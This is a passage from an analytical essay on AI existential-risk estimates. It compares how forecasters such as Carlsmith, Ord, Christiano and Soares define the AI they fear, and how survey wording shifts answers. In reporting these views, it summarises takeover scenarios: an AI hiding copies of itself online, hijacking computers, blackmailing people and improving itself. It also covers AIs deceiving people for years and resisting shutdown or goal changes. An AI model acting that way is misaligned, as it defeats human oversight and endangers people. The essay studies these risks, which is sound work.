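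Strategic awareness is the hardest part to judge. A chatbot can explain why an AI might want more computing power, but Carlsmith requires the system to use such knowledge in its own plans, and a chatbot's answers don't show whether it does.

Premise 1 is probably already true on a lenient reading, since it requires only that people could build such a system at an acceptable cost. It is not yet true on the stricter threshold that Carlsmith prefers, which requires machines to do nearly every job, including housework, better and more cheaply than people.

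For illustration, take the lenient reading and set premise 1 to 100%:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.079

The total rises from 5.1% to 7.9% although nobody has changed their mind about how dangerous APS systems are. Treating the incentives in premise 2 as certain too raises it to 9.9%. A newspaper could then report that the estimate had nearly doubled, when the only change was that two forecasts had come true.

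The calculation keeps the estimates for the other premises fixed, but they would probably change. As with the Metaculus forecasts for different AGI dates, an earlier arrival raises the risk because it leaves more time for harm before the deadline and less time beforehand to learn how to make AI safe. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 partly reflects the thought that fifty years is a long time to make progress. Experience with real systems could raise or lower the risk.

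Someone who defines APS systems loosely enough to include this year's AI should expect less of the systems that only just qualify. The 7.9% would still be the risk up to 2070 from all APS systems, including ones nobody has designed yet, so it would be a bad estimate of the danger from the models on sale now.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, an increase that faster progress alone can't easily explain. By the same arithmetic, complete certainty about premise 1 would have brought the total to only 7.9%, or just under 10% with the extra one or two points for scenarios outside the premises. He had probably become more worried about what such systems would do, or about how people would respond.

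### A reviewer who expects the danger later

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own probabilities, and their answers for premise 1 ranged from 10% to more than 99%. Part of that spread must come from disagreement about the speed of AI progress, but some may come from different ideas of what counts as an APS system.

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) gave premise 1 a 25% chance. He thought dangerous APS systems would arrive well after other very capable AI, such as human-level language models. By then, he expected people to have years of experience and many AI tools for defending computer networks or doing alignment research, and a misaligned system would have to compete with all of this. He compared such a system to Amazon, which is powerful and has its own interests, but which society more or less keeps in check.

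Aschenbrenner therefore thought catastrophe would need something more specific than an APS system going wrong. It would take either "foom", a sudden jump to overwhelming ability, or deception on a huge scale, in which many different AIs appear harmless for years while people hand them more and more control, including over rival armies. That kind of deception would require extremely advanced long-range planning. He kept the wording of the six premises, but the system he feared is well above the APS minimum.

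Carlsmith replied that no single system has to win and the systems need not cooperate. He imagined a world of powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold each other in check indefinitely, while people could no longer compete with any of them. He thought that using weaker or imperfectly controlled AI for defence would be "a temporary fix if it works at all", assuming the leading systems kept improving.

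This exchange reveals more about capability than most of the original argument does. Carlsmith describes a world where people can manage the early systems for a while but not later ones. He also agreed that the long-range planning would need to be fairly sophisticated, and wrote that he was "explicitly forecasting something more advanced than human-level language models". That counts against the most lenient reading of premise 1.

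The two also disagreed about near misses. Aschenbrenner could imagine people shutting down a frightening failure, then imposing a moratorium on APS systems while they used narrower AI to help solve alignment. Carlsmith answered that there might be only a narrow range of ability in which an AI is strong enough to scare the whole world into stopping but too weak to succeed. If progress is fast, the world could pass through that range in a few months.

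Aschenbrenner also halved premise 5 to 20% and lowered premise 6 to 50%, because he thought any AI that people failed to stop would probably be only subtly misaligned and might even have better values than humans. His total was about 0.5%, or about 1.3% using Carlsmith's probability for premise 1.

### A reviewer who replaced the system

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed the assumed capability stage in a different way. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) assigns probabilities to the three premises of a shorter version of the argument. The premises are that APS systems become feasible by 2070, that aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones that look worth using, and that the misaligned ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith gave these premises 65%, 35% and 20%, again giving a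 product of about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%.

But Soares replaced Carlsmith's definition with his own concept of AI worth worrying about, which is AI capable of long and deep reasoning, "sufficient for accessing the Scary Stuff". His main example of the scary stuff is designing microscopic machines that spread silently into every human body and then kill everyone at once. He called his concept the broader one and acknowledged that the substitution might explain some of the apparent disagreement.

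Soares's definition is broader in that it requires less planning and puts little weight on strategic awareness, but it seems to demand much more raw ability. An APS system might be a superb political strategist and still be unable to design a molecular weapon. The 85% and the 65% therefore refer to different technologies, and the real gap between the two men's timelines is probably larger than 20 points.

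In his replies, Carlsmith asked how Soares's numbers would change if the gap were larger between AGI and AI that can build lethal nanotechnology mostly by thinking. He found it harder to construct takeover scenarios without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking. According to Rob Bensinger's summary of Soares's answers, Soares thought it nearly obvious that deep enough reasoning would give an AI a decisive advantage. Soares also thought that a dangerous AGI that had escaped control could become more dangerous surprisingly quickly, for instance by improving itself.

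Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about whether an AI's power grows gradually with its ability. Soares argued that an AI that gets 90% of the way to understanding its nanomachines does not get machines with 90% of the effect. Carlsmith pointed to aircraft, which flew only hundreds of feet in 1903 and took years to reach the range needed to cross the Atlantic. If Carlsmith is right, there should be a long period in which AI is powerful but beatable, and the risk during that period is worth estimating separately. That period barely exists if Soares is right, so a single estimate for "AI" would leave out little.

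### Many actors and many steps

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave premise 1 the same 65% as Carlsmith but was more pessimistic about most of the later premises. He gave premises 2 to 6 probabilities of 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, for an overall estimate of 30%. Each change from Carlsmith's numbers at most doubles the result, but together they multiply it almost sixfold.

Lifland estimated a 35–40% risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI, whether or not it followed the six steps. The additional 5 to 10 points cover everything the premises exclude, which could include disasters caused by AI below the APS bar. They also cover cases such as the release of a dangerous system that never looked worth using. He did not divide those points further, so they are only an upper limit on the risk he gave to weaker AI.

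He also thought the premises lead people to underestimate how many groups will build such systems. Readers tend to ask how likely a particular APS system, or set of systems, is to disempower humanity. They should also ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody releases one that does. That state has to last, and rules and defences that stop every dangerous release in the first year of APS systems may fail ten years later, when the systems are more capable and more groups can build them.

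Carlsmith agreed that avoiding catastrophe requires this kind of state and accepted that he could have emphasised it more. He did not want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, because that would require accounting for misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI.

Lifland and Soares both suspected that the six-step format pushes estimates down. People are reluctant to answer 97% even when the evidence supports it, and several cautious answers of 80% multiply to a small number. Carlsmith had anticipated this objection, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. He pointed out that a one-step forecast can hide how many separate things have to happen, and that his three-premise version gave about the same total. This is only mildly reassuring because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

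The table repeats the earlier illustration for all four people, with premise 1 set to 100% and their other answers unchanged.

| | Premise 1 | Original total | Total if premise 1 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Soares (using his own concept) | 85% | 77% | 90% |

Aschenbrenner's figure quadruples because he had given premise 1 only a one-in-four chance. Carlsmith's estimate was about ten times Aschenbrenner's and is now about four times as high, so timing explains a good part of their disagreement. It explains much less of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, which falls only from fifteenfold to elevenfold.

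### Christiano's split

All these estimates add steps to the argument, but none divides the risk by capability stage. Paul Christiano came closer in 2023, when he published several answers to the question of how likely a really bad outcome from AI was.

| What the figure covers | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI that people build takes over | 15% |
| That AI does not take over, but builds smarter AI, and a takeover follows | 7% |
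| Any AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. Unusually, the first two rows separate the AI that people make from the AI that it makes. By his numbers, about two thirds of the takeover risk comes from the AI that people make.

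In the two-stage formula, the simplest estimate of the second generation's hazard is 7 ÷ 85, or about 8%, where 85% is the chance that human-built AI does not take over. By this estimate, the second stage is about half as dangerous as the first, which fits the idea that a trustworthy first generation would help make its successors safe.

However, the division assumes that the world reaches the second stage whenever human-built AI fails to take over. The 85% includes worlds where nobody builds AI capable of takeover, where people build such AI but it never builds anything smarter, and where a different disaster happens first. If there is an 80% chance that people ever build AI capable of taking over, the first hazard is 15 ÷ 80, or about 19%, and the second is 7 ÷ 65, or about 11%.

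Suppose also that all the damage to humanity's future from causes other than takeover happens before smarter AI exists. That damage accounts for 24 of the 46 points, so the second stage begins in only 41% of worlds. Its hazard is then 7 ÷ 41, or about 17%, which is nearly as high as the first stage's. The 80% and the order of events are invented, but they show that Christiano's numbers are consistent with later systems being either much safer than the early ones or about equally dangerous.

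The split is also based on who built the AI, which is only a rough guide to how capable it is. People might build a superintelligence over many years, and an AI's first successor might be only slightly better than its maker. The second generation could also come soon after the first. When a reader asked about timing, Christiano answered that almost all the takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI, although his estimates weren't precise enough to separate the periods. A survey question with a ten-year limit after AGI would therefore cover nearly all of his 22% but wouldn't show how it divides between the two generations.

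In the same discussion, Christiano also gave figures for a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover. He put the chance that human-built systems take over at about 50%, and the chance of eventual takeover at 80–90% if the lack of effort continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong. Taken at face value, these figures imply a second-stage hazard of 60–80%, since later takeovers would have to account for 30 to 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points. Effort would then reduce the first hazard by a factor of about three and the second by a factor of seven or more. These factors are very rough, because Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent supposition, but they suggest that the 8% depends heavily on work that people and AI systems have yet to do.

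### One person's several dooms

Christiano has given estimates of 15%, 22% and 46%, and someone could quote any of them as his p(doom). The 15% is the risk of takeover by the AI systems people build, and the 22% also includes takeover by those systems' successors. The 46% covers any irreversible damage to humanity's future soon after powerful AI arrives, including damage that no AI intends. If "doom" means mass death, his estimate is 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes.

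One reader, whose own estimate was 80–90%, was surprised by the 46% because they had thought Christiano's number was closer to 20% than to 50%. His number can accurately be described as close to either, because the 22% and the 46% are answers to different questions.

The reader also wondered what to call the 46%, since "AI risk" seems wrong if more than half of it doesn't come from AI taking over. That part of the figure doesn't specify any system that fails. It assumes that powerful AI exists and covers any harm people do to themselves in the following ten years, perhaps using AI that obeys them perfectly.

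Christiano warned against reading much into the differences. He asked people to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. A 7-point difference between two of his answers could easily be smaller than that day-to-day variation. Only the 15% was related to his day job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. Distinguishing the questions is still useful, because uncertainty about each number does not make the numbers interchangeable.

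## Books and public statements

Christiano posted five figures for readers who cared how they differed. A book for a general audience usually has space for one figure, and a speaker in an interview may give it with only a few words of context.

The best-known figure of this kind is from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He gives a 1 in 10 chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and a 1 in 6 chance of such a catastrophe from all causes combined. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. As Hadshar notes, this is broader than the near-extinction in the 2022 tournament's question, and Ord's period ends in 2120, not 2100.

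### How Ord reached 1 in 10

In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord split his estimate of existential risk from AI into two parts. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something "more intelligent than humanity" this century and, if they did, an 80% chance that humanity would get through the transition still in charge of its future. His estimate of the risk is therefore about 10% (0.50 × 0.20).

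In the book, Ord writes that he started from the expert community's view that AI agents have about a one in two chance of outperforming humans "in almost every task" within a century. The book's pages on AI, which the post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces, cite the 2016 survey of AI researchers. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. They would presumably have given a good deal more than 50% by 2120, so Ord was either more cautious than the respondents or had a stronger system in mind.

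Ord's descriptions could refer to either the surveys' high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or superintelligence. AI that does almost every task better than a human worker is close to HLMI. AI that is "more intelligent than humanity", read literally, is more intelligent than everyone put together, which is superintelligence. Ord's *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, adapted from the same chapter, uses a third phrase, agents with "intelligence that surpasses our own".

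The argument behind the 20% is that humans control their future and chimpanzees don't because humans have greater mental abilities. AI that surpassed people in almost every domain would remove that advantage. Ord adds that nobody knows how to write human values into such a system's goals, and that a sufficiently intelligent system would resist attempts to switch it off or change those goals.

Ord also sketches how a takeover might go. The AI hides thousands of copies of itself online, takes over millions of insecure computers, steals money, and pays or blackmails people to work for it. He points out that criminals of ordinary intelligence have already done all of this. The AI then has to gain more power, and one way he suggests is to use the hijacked computers to raise its own intelligence "far beyond the human level". In that version, the AI that takes over is a successor to the one researchers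 built. The 50% in Ord's calculation is the chance of reaching the first system, while some of the 20% is risk from the second.

Ord's estimate therefore sets a minimum capability for the failing system, AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything, but no maximum. He also mentions two other threats, people gradually handing more power to AI and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful systems, but does not make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes them. His list of risks has a separate entry, at 1 in 50, for other human-made dangers, which covers dystopias. A dictator who rules through an obedient superintelligence could fit under that entry or the one for AI.

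### What Ord has said since

When Ord wrote the book, the most impressive AI systems were ones like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go and surpassed the best human players within hours. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk in February 2024, Ord said the scenario he had focused on did not directly apply to language models, because they are not inherently agents. He also said their training on human writing gives them a great deal of information about human values, though they might not act on those values. He thought competition between companies had increased the risk and government attention had reduced it. He called the picture for AI mixed and said none of the book's rounded figures had "moved that far".

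One of these changes, the shift from programs that learn by playing against themselves to language models, affects the capability stage. Nothing about self-play would slow a program's progress at the human level. Language models learn from human text, which quickly raises them towards that level, and Ord thought they might then plateau or improve more slowly. A single figure for "the transition" leaves out little if AI passes quickly through the human range. If progress slows there, the same 1 in 10 has to cover a long period of roughly human-level systems as well as whatever comes after. AI's recent proofs resolving famous mathematical problems suggest that any plateau was short in mathematics, but other fields may differ.

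In 2025, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked Ord on its podcast whether his estimate had gone up or down, and he said, "I'm not sure." He also said the first human-level systems might be expensive to run. If developers get the extra ability by having a model think for longer about each task, instead of training a bigger model, an hour of work that might have cost a dollar could cost $10,000. At that price, nobody could afford the several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's argument. High running costs would therefore move some of the risk from the first human-level systems to later, cheaper ones.

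In 2020 Ord had described the system he worried about by its intelligence, but by July 2026 he was describing it by its power. He told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant AI that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress and is so capable that "if they wanted to, they could take over the world". Ord thinks a system can be highly intelligent without yet being powerful. He compares a superintelligence fresh from a data centre to a brilliant new graduate, who might need six months to twenty years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level.

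The new date also affects the old calculation, because a 50% chance by 2038 implies a much higher chance by 2120. If that chance is 90%, a number invented for illustration, and the chance of failing the transition is still 20%, the total risk is 18%. Ord usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten and warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Since 18% still rounds to 1 in 10, his published figure could stay the same even if the underlying risk nearly doubled.

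### AI in a list of dangers

Ord's figures appear in the book as a list of risks over the next hundred years, which includes these:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord wrote in 2020 that "our current and foreseeable systems pose no threat to humanity at large", which means that his entire 1 in 10 estimate for AI came from systems that nobody had built. That estimate has to include the probability that someone will build them. The nuclear estimate needs no such factor because nuclear weapons already exist. It depends on how likely a war is and how likely that war is to ruin humanity's future.

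Ord thought that the AI of 2020 posed no existential threat, and that AI surpassing humanity, if it arrived, would carry about 200 times the risk of nuclear war (20% against 0.1%). His list gives only a single figure for AI, a hundred times the one for nuclear war, so a reader could easily conclude that existing AI is a hundred times as dangerous as existing missiles.

Engineered pandemics are an intermediate case. Dangerous pathogens already exist, but Ord is also concerned about weapons programmes and groups that might try to design a disease to kill everyone. Their chances of success depend partly on how far biotechnology advances, so his 1 in 30 estimate also assumes an unstated stage of biotechnology.

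Comparisons between lists have the same weakness. Hadshar puts Ord's 10% in a table with the tournament's figures, Carlsmith's 5% and several others, one as low as 0.0005%. She warns in a heading note that definitions and dates may differ, but doesn't mention the level of AI. She also finds that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks. This is roughly true for nuclear war and natural dangers, but Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is only about five times theirs (0.38% against 0.074%). Some of that difference could come from the superforecasters' doubts that AGI would arrive in time.

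### Two later books

William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, gives a lower figure in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In an endnote quoted in the review *My take on What We Owe the Future*, he puts the possibility of misaligned AI takeover at "around 3 percent this century". He adds that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. The review calls 3% too low.

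MacAskill specifies an outcome, a cause and a deadline, but not what AI system he assumes or the minimum capability of the system that fails. His outcome is narrower than Ord's if Ord's figure includes misuse, and his period is about twenty years shorter. Because Ord gives his estimate a threefold margin of error, it is hard to tell how much they disagree about AI itself.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander imagines a country that is losing the race to superintelligence attacking the one that is winning. Such a war would happen because of an AI that did not yet exist. An estimate of the risk of misaligned takeover would exclude the war because no AI system would have failed, but a broad estimate of "risk from AI" might include it.

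*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives no percentage estimate of the risk. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They specify the system that would cause the catastrophe more fully than Ord or MacAskill does, by stating both its capability and how it is built.

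The book's claim is conditional, so it corresponds to Ord's second factor and leaves the first one open. Suppose a reader fully accepts the book's argument but gives only a 10% chance that anyone will build such a system this century, perhaps because they expect governments to prevent it. That reader would put the total risk from AI at 10%, as Ord does, but the two would disagree about almost everything a government should do if a company announced that it was about to finish such a system.

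Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is also explicitly conditional on techniques not changing much. In an online discussion of how to ask about doom, one person suggested asking for the risk if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. Another replied that developers will be using different techniques by then, so the answer could drastically overestimate the actual risk. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that point without changing their claim. A journalist who reported the claim as "a near-100% chance of doom" would have left out the condition.

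### Figures from interviews and forums

Often-cited estimates include those of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks; Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

| Person | What the figure covers | Figure | System specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024 | AI causes human extinction within thirty years | 10–20% | Neither |
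| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Neither |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | 35% | Neither |

Amodei's phrase has no date and no definite outcome. It could cover extinction, a permanent dictatorship or a disaster from which people recover, and each of these could involve a different level of AI capability.

Hinton gave his range of 10–20% on BBC radio, explaining that people have never had to deal with "things more intelligent than ourselves". That reason concerns AI beyond the human level, but his figure covers extinction caused by any AI. He has also said that his own estimate is above 50% and that he lowers it to allow for colleagues who are less worried. Averaging his range with those colleagues' figures therefore counts their opinions twice. In May 2023 Hinton and other prominent researchers signed a short public statement that the risk of human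 extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories of this statement, which Ord described in his talk, did not have to agree on a probability, a date or a kind of AI system.

In a discussion of the February 2026 summit survey, another participant asked Shlegeris for the probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris answered that the probability of AI takeover in that period was "like 35%", and said he mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of what would follow. If AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people then alive to die, on average, and gives about a 25% chance of literal extinction. Combining the two estimates gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction (0.35 × 0.25). That figure covers more than the ten years in the question, because Greenblatt's 25% includes extinction up to three hundred years after a takeover.

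The same participant asked how long it would take to get from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence. An answer would have helped show what kind of AI Shlegeris expected to take over, but he declined to give a number, which he said might depend on fine details of the definitions. He said only that his views were similar to the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, superintelligence can follow automated research within months, so a ten-year period could include every stage from human level upwards.

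### Alexander's separate gaps

Alexander ties his estimate to a much more definite point. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, then estimates how long after AGI three other things will happen.

| What happens after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
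| AI does at least half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No figure |
| Humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander's 20% for AIs that want humanity gone applies to the last row, which he calls the point of no return. By his medians, AGI will have existed for ten years by then, and AI beyond the top geniuses for about six. Quoting the 20% as the risk from AGI therefore applies it to a system that he expects people to be able to stop. The order isn't certain, because he thinks an AI that became extraordinarily good at persuasion could talk people out of stopping it before it was superintelligent or in wide use.

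His account suggests that an earlier, moderately capable hostile AI would be more likely to alert people to the danger than to defeat them. He sees a 50% chance of a warning shot before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks did. The AI responsible would have to be capable enough to control something important and do deliberate harm with it, but not patient enough to wait until nobody could stop it.

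Alexander's 20% estimate has no deadline, which affects how he accounts for a pause in AI development. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger completely, his estimate should fall to 12% (0.60 × 0.20). He keeps it at 20% because a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". He also thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that would have been safer anyway.

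Adding a deadline to the question would change the result. A thirty-year pause could move the point of no return past 2060, and someone with Alexander's beliefs would then have to give a much lower figure for catastrophe by 2050. Alexander says his unrounded estimates are a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it when he allows for one, and that he rounds both to 20%. He admits that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

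### A one-in-a-million estimate

Some figures are low enough to raise the question of stage by themselves. Greenblatt understood Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, to believe that the chance of misaligned AGI killing all humans by 2032 was around one in a million. On its face, this specifies the failing system as AGI. Greenblatt still could not tell what Achiam believed, and asked which of four reasons lay behind it:

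- AGI will not exist by 2032.
- AI much smarter than humans could take over, but AGI could not, and the smarter AI will not exist by 2032.
- Misaligned AI could cause problems, but not a takeover or extinction.
- AI could take over, but would leave some people alive.

The second reason is entirely about capability stage. Someone who held it could estimate the risk at one in a million for 2032 and still give a high figure for 2050, when the smarter AI might exist, while someone who held the third reason would give a low figure for both dates.

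Suppose that Achiam gave AGI a 20% chance by 2032 and shared Greenblatt's 25% estimate for extinction after a takeover. For the total risk to be one in a million, the chance of a takeover given AGI would have to be 1 in 50,000 (0.000001 ÷ 0.20 ÷ 0.25). The first and fourth reasons therefore explain very little of his low estimate, unless he was almost certain about one of them. The second or third must explain most of it, and both would require extraordinary confidence over such a short period.

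Greenblatt guessed that the third reason was the right one. He thought Achiam probably saw misalignment as a problem but not an existential one, and saw the existential danger in other effects of AGI, such as new superweapons in a war between great powers. If so, readers can infer little from the one-in-a-million estimate about Achiam's overall concern about AI.

Greenblatt suggested a better question, the probability of a violent takeover by misaligned AI if AGI exists by 2032. By AGI he meant AI that can make top human experts obsolete in most non-physical tasks, and by violent he meant that many people die or come to harm. He explained that the answer should include takeovers by later, more powerful systems, since the question fixed only the date by which AGI exists. Like many of the survey questions, his specifies which system is assumed to exist but not which system causes the catastrophe,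 though he told the respondent that this was left open.

### The case against p(doom)

Yudkowsky, who is as worried as anyone in this debate, objects to people exchanging p(doom) figures. In 2008 he advised against turning non-numerical reasoning into what look like numerical probabilities: "Numbers should come from numbers." He thinks people would learn more about each other's views by asking what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Neel Nanda, whose own figure has appeared in the press, also says he hates the p(doom) question.

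One supporter of this position compared p(doom) to an average. Two people with different lists of numbers might both report an average of seven and decide that they agree, although the lists have nothing in common. Before they spoke, they were at least aware that they knew nothing about each other's lists. Two people with the same p(doom) can be misled in the same way if they have different AI systems in mind.

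Critics found Yudkowsky's replacement no clearer. It doesn't specify whose policy, and several measures might be enough together even if none is enough alone. A policy can also reduce the risk without removing it, so people still have to specify whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. Some thought it reasonable to ask specifically for the probability of AI takeover, as long as nobody confused it with the probability of extinction or of losing everything valuable about the future.

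Others defended p(doom) as a rough first question. The host of a debate programme about AI risk agreed that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time, but said that more than a third of his guests gave figures outside the range from 10% to 90%. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball much easier to follow once Tegmark had given a figure above 90% and Ball one below 0.1%. Different definitions alone can't explain a gap that wide, but the figures don't show whether the two men disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is or about whether anyone will build it.

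A participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament found it frustrating to argue over a well-defined version of p(doom), but learned from doing so that the main disagreement was over whether AI would be transformative this century. The number was useful there because people had months to ask one another about the reasoning behind it, which readers of a book or newspaper cannot do.

Yudkowsky's question does help identify the capability stage, because anyone proposing a policy has to say what people may not build. One participant in the discussion wanted a permanent halt before AGI, arguing that superintelligence would soon follow and that nobody could keep control of it. The participant thus saw superintelligence as the danger, although the halt would come earlier. Ord told Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium on superintelligence itself. He worries that many developers might then gather just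 below that level, ready to race ahead if the moratorium ended.

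## Experiments on question wording

If a question doesn't state the capability stage, how much that matters depends partly on how much other wording changes affect the answers. Researchers have tested several such changes by asking similar people, and sometimes the same people, nearly the same question in different words.

### All tasks or all occupations

The clearest test of how people react to the name of an AI system used forecasts of dates instead of risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues gave random subsets of respondents one of two descriptions of AI that outperforms people at everything. One group of 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 people estimated when "full automation of labor" would be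 feasible, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey instructions for both groups were to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

| Combined forecast | HLMI (all tasks) | Full automation (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
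| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

Respondents put full automation 69 years later than HLMI. It should come no later than HLMI, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts, but they suggest several explanations. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents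 may also have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or have considered when employers would adopt the machines despite being instructed not to.

The jobs respondents named count somewhat against the explanation about physical work. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. People who were mainly worried about robots would presumably have named more physical jobs, such as plumbing.

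Even with the same definition of HLMI, respondents' forecasts depended on the question format. Half of them received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and their forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years. The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities, and their forecasts gave a 50% chance within 34 years.

A risk question about something like "full automation" could therefore get a different answer from one about HLMI, even if its writer considered the two equivalent. Suppose someone shares the survey's combined forecasts and thinks that either kind of AI, if it arrives, has a 10% chance of immediately causing a catastrophe. They would put the risk from HLMI by 2047 at 5% (0.50 × 0.10). A straight line between the two dates in the table gives full automation about a 15% chance of arriving by 2047, so they would put its risk at only 1.5%. The difference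 shrinks with a later deadline, because both systems become likely to exist.

AI Impacts did not ask about the risk from full automation, so nobody knows how much that wording would change a risk estimate made on the assumption that such machines exist. The closest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 follow-up survey. When it replaced "AGI" with "transformative AI", the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 fell by half, while the superforecasters' median stayed the same.

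### Percentages or odds

Changing how members of the public gave their answers had a far larger effect. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's results with the institute, describes them as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

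In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each disaster. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Those answers are lower than the original ones by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

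The second version changed both the format and the examples, so it isn't clear which mattered more. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger says that when the institute later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction is about as unlikely as anything they could think of. If so, 1 in 30 million is no better a measure of their beliefs than 2%.

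Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, who was interviewing him, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the answer he remembered, about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess is weak evidence, but it shows how examples might correct people who have no feeling for small probabilities.

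Percentages may have the opposite problem, because people mostly see them in the middle of the range, as in election forecasts. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15%.

At the time of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not yet tried the odds version on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on these groups because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be a hundred or a thousand times smaller and still drastically change every published estimate.

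Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents might be affected to some extent. They doubt that more examples would make the answers radically lower, because the researchers who had thought most about AI risk gave higher numbers. This is weak reassurance, since those researchers also answered in percentages.

The answer format matters less for comparing published estimates than its huge effect suggests. Nearly all the estimates are percentages, so if percentages inflate the answers, they probably inflate both sides of most comparisons. The capability stage varies from one question to the next, so its effect does not cancel out. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs the actual probability, and the format is the more serious problem for that purpose.

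### What people count as doom

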